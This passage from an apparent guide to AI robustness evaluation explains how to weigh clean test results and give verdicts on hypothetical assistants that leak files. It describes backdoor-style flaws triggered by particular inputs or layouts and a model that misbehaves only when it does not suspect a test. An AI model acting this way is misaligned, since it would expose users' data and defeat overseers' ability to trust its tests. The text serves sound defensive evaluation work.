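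Good behaviour is much stronger evidence that a model is healthy when a flawed model would probably have behaved badly. For example, Dubiński and colleagues used poisonous fish recipes to produce a flaw that showed up when users mentioned a fishing trip but not a road trip. A hundred good answers about road trips would barely help to show whether an unknown model has this flaw, while a hundred about fishing trips would favour a healthy model by about 9,000 to 1.

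Feynman's warning and Carlsmith's complaint are therefore compatible. The earlier shuttle flights were weak evidence of safety because a dangerous shuttle would probably have survived them too. Good behaviour in unfamiliar conditions can be strong evidence if a bad system would have failed under those conditions.

The table applies this to the assistants. As before, it treats A as certain to pass.

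| Result | How far it favours A over B | How far it favours A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean answers, none in the template | 1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1,000 clean answers to public requests drawn at random | 1.2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30,000 clean answers, none in the template | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| One clean answer in the template | Rules out B | 1.0001 to 1 |

If the judging model missed one leak in ten, "rules out" would weaken to 10 to 1. Three clean template answers would then give 1,000 to 1, if the judge's mistakes were independent.

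Test awareness can make an impressive result almost useless as evidence. Suppose a flawed model misbehaves in half of all unfamiliar situations, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspects one, ten clean results favour a sound model by about 1,000 to 1. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares could make a similar point about a model that would misbehave only once it was much more capable, since it would pass today's tests as easily as a sound one.

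### Writing the finding

Most readers of an evaluation want a verdict they can act on, and half a page is enough. The verdict should state the robustness claim with its five blanks filled in, then the evidence for each kind of change, what nobody tested, and who or what keeps bad inputs away. It should end with the changes that would invalidate the finding, such as a new version of the model, a new tool or a different group of users.

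There are four verdicts. A system is robust within a stated range if the evidence supports the claim across that range. It is protected by its surroundings if the model would fail on inputs that could otherwise easily arrive, but somebody dependably keeps them out or limits what the model can do with them. It is lucky if failures are common among the close cases and nothing dependable prevents them. The verdict is undetermined if we can't tell from the evidence which of these applies.

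These are the findings for the programmer's company:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, with the model, its instructions and its file access fixed | Leaks on at most 1 in 1,000 of the programmer's requests | Leaks in at most 1 in 1,000 answers, in every layout the programmer's software can send | Leaks in at most 1 in 1,000 answers to any one request | Never leaks on an input that anyone can now produce |
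| Evidence | No leaks on 1,000 prompts that the developer chose | Layout: no leaks in 19 layouts, but a leak every time in the template | Sampling: about ten leaks in 100,000 answers. Wording and layout: no effect | Wording, layout and sampling: no leaks. The developer knows of one input that would cause one |
| What nobody tested | The programmer's own requests, other layouts, French, hidden cues | French, long conversations | French, long conversations | The input that would cause a leak |
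| What keeps bad inputs away | Unknown | Nothing | Nothing could, since any request can fail | The difficulty of factoring |
| What would void the finding | New evidence, good or bad | A repaired model or a dependable filter | A new model or new sampling settings | Somebody factoring the number |
| Verdict | Undetermined | Lucky | Robust within the stated range | Robust within the stated range, for now |

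More evidence can improve the verdict on A even if A doesn't change. If 3,000 requests drawn at random from the programmer's own work produced no leaks, the 95% upper bound on A's leak rate for that work would be just under 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator could call A robust on average for that work. But A could still fail every time on a layout used in 1 in 10,000 requests.

B needs a separate finding for the person with the phone. B is protected by its surroundings if the company that makes the phone app commits to sending only plain text. If the app merely happens to send plain text this year, B is lucky, for the same reason it was lucky behind the old mail gateway.

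The verdict on C depends on the limit in the claim. C is robust if the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak per answer. For a company that could not survive a single leak in a million requests, C fails the claim, and a first month without leaks would be luck.

D is the hardest case, because no one is responsible for keeping factoring difficult. D's finding should have a date on it and the name of someone who follows the research. Without such a person, the company would keep relying on the finding after it stopped being true.

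The company should agree on the voiding conditions before anything goes wrong, because people tend to relax them afterwards. Feynman describes how this happened with the shuttle's engines. The original rule required two sample engines each to run without failure for twice as long as the engine they certified. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, by which time somebody had already found a crack. They then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI developer could do the same by deciding, after B's first leak, that a leak counts only if an outsider opens the file.

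### What to do about a lucky system

A finding of luck leaves three useful responses, and a company can combine them.

The developer can change the model, for example by training B to refuse improper requests in the template. This is the only response that can remove the flaw wherever B is used. But training may shrink the flaw without removing it, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with a coding template, so the developer should test the repaired model on new variants of the template as well as those used in training. The repair also makes B a different model, so the developer needs to recheck the rest of the evidence.

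The company can instead guard the inputs. This is usually quicker, but the filter has to be good enough to support the claim. If a filter stops 99% of template requests, B will still leak on 1 in 100 of them, which is ten times the limit that B's finding sets for each layout. Averaged over everything the programmer sends, the rate would be 1 in 1,000, which just meets a limit on the average. Companies also tend to leave guards behind when they move a model, and a guard that has never visibly done anything is easy to cut when budgets shrink.

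Or the company can leave everything as it is and watch for the conditions to change, by counting how often the template appears or following the research on factoring. This takes little effort and suits repairable harms, but it may give no warning before the first failure. People also stop watching. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments on failed terrorist attacks. Over time, people came to think that the attacks had been further from succeeding and that similar attacks were less of a risk, although nothing about the original attempt had changed. A written rule helps, such as switching off B's file access when the template's share of requests doubles, because acting then doesn't depend on anyone feeling worried.

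The sensible order for the programmer's company is to cut off B's access to the payroll today, install a filter this week, and then ask the developer for a repaired model. Only monitoring would be a poor choice because one request in ten already uses the template.

### Common mistakes in giving a verdict

The most common mistake is to call every imperfect system lucky. C sometimes leaks, as any human clerk would, but luck plays little part in any single safe answer it gives. If any possible failure made a safe outcome lucky, every safe outcome would count as lucky, and the word would not help anyone choose between B and C.

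Several other mistakes are easy to make:

- Treating "undetermined" as a polite word for "lucky". Nobody has found a flaw in A. A company may still refuse to use it where a leak would be ruinous, but the reason is a lack of evidence, and more testing could supply it.
- Changing the verdict because of one outcome. If C leaks on its first day, the finding of 1 in 10,000 may still be right. Three leaks in its first 1,000 answers would be different, because a system with that failure rate would do so badly less than once in 6,000 tries.
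- Giving the model credit for its guard. A year in which a filter blocked every template request is evidence about the filter, not about B.
- Carrying a verdict over from one group of users to another, such as from people on their phones to the programmer.
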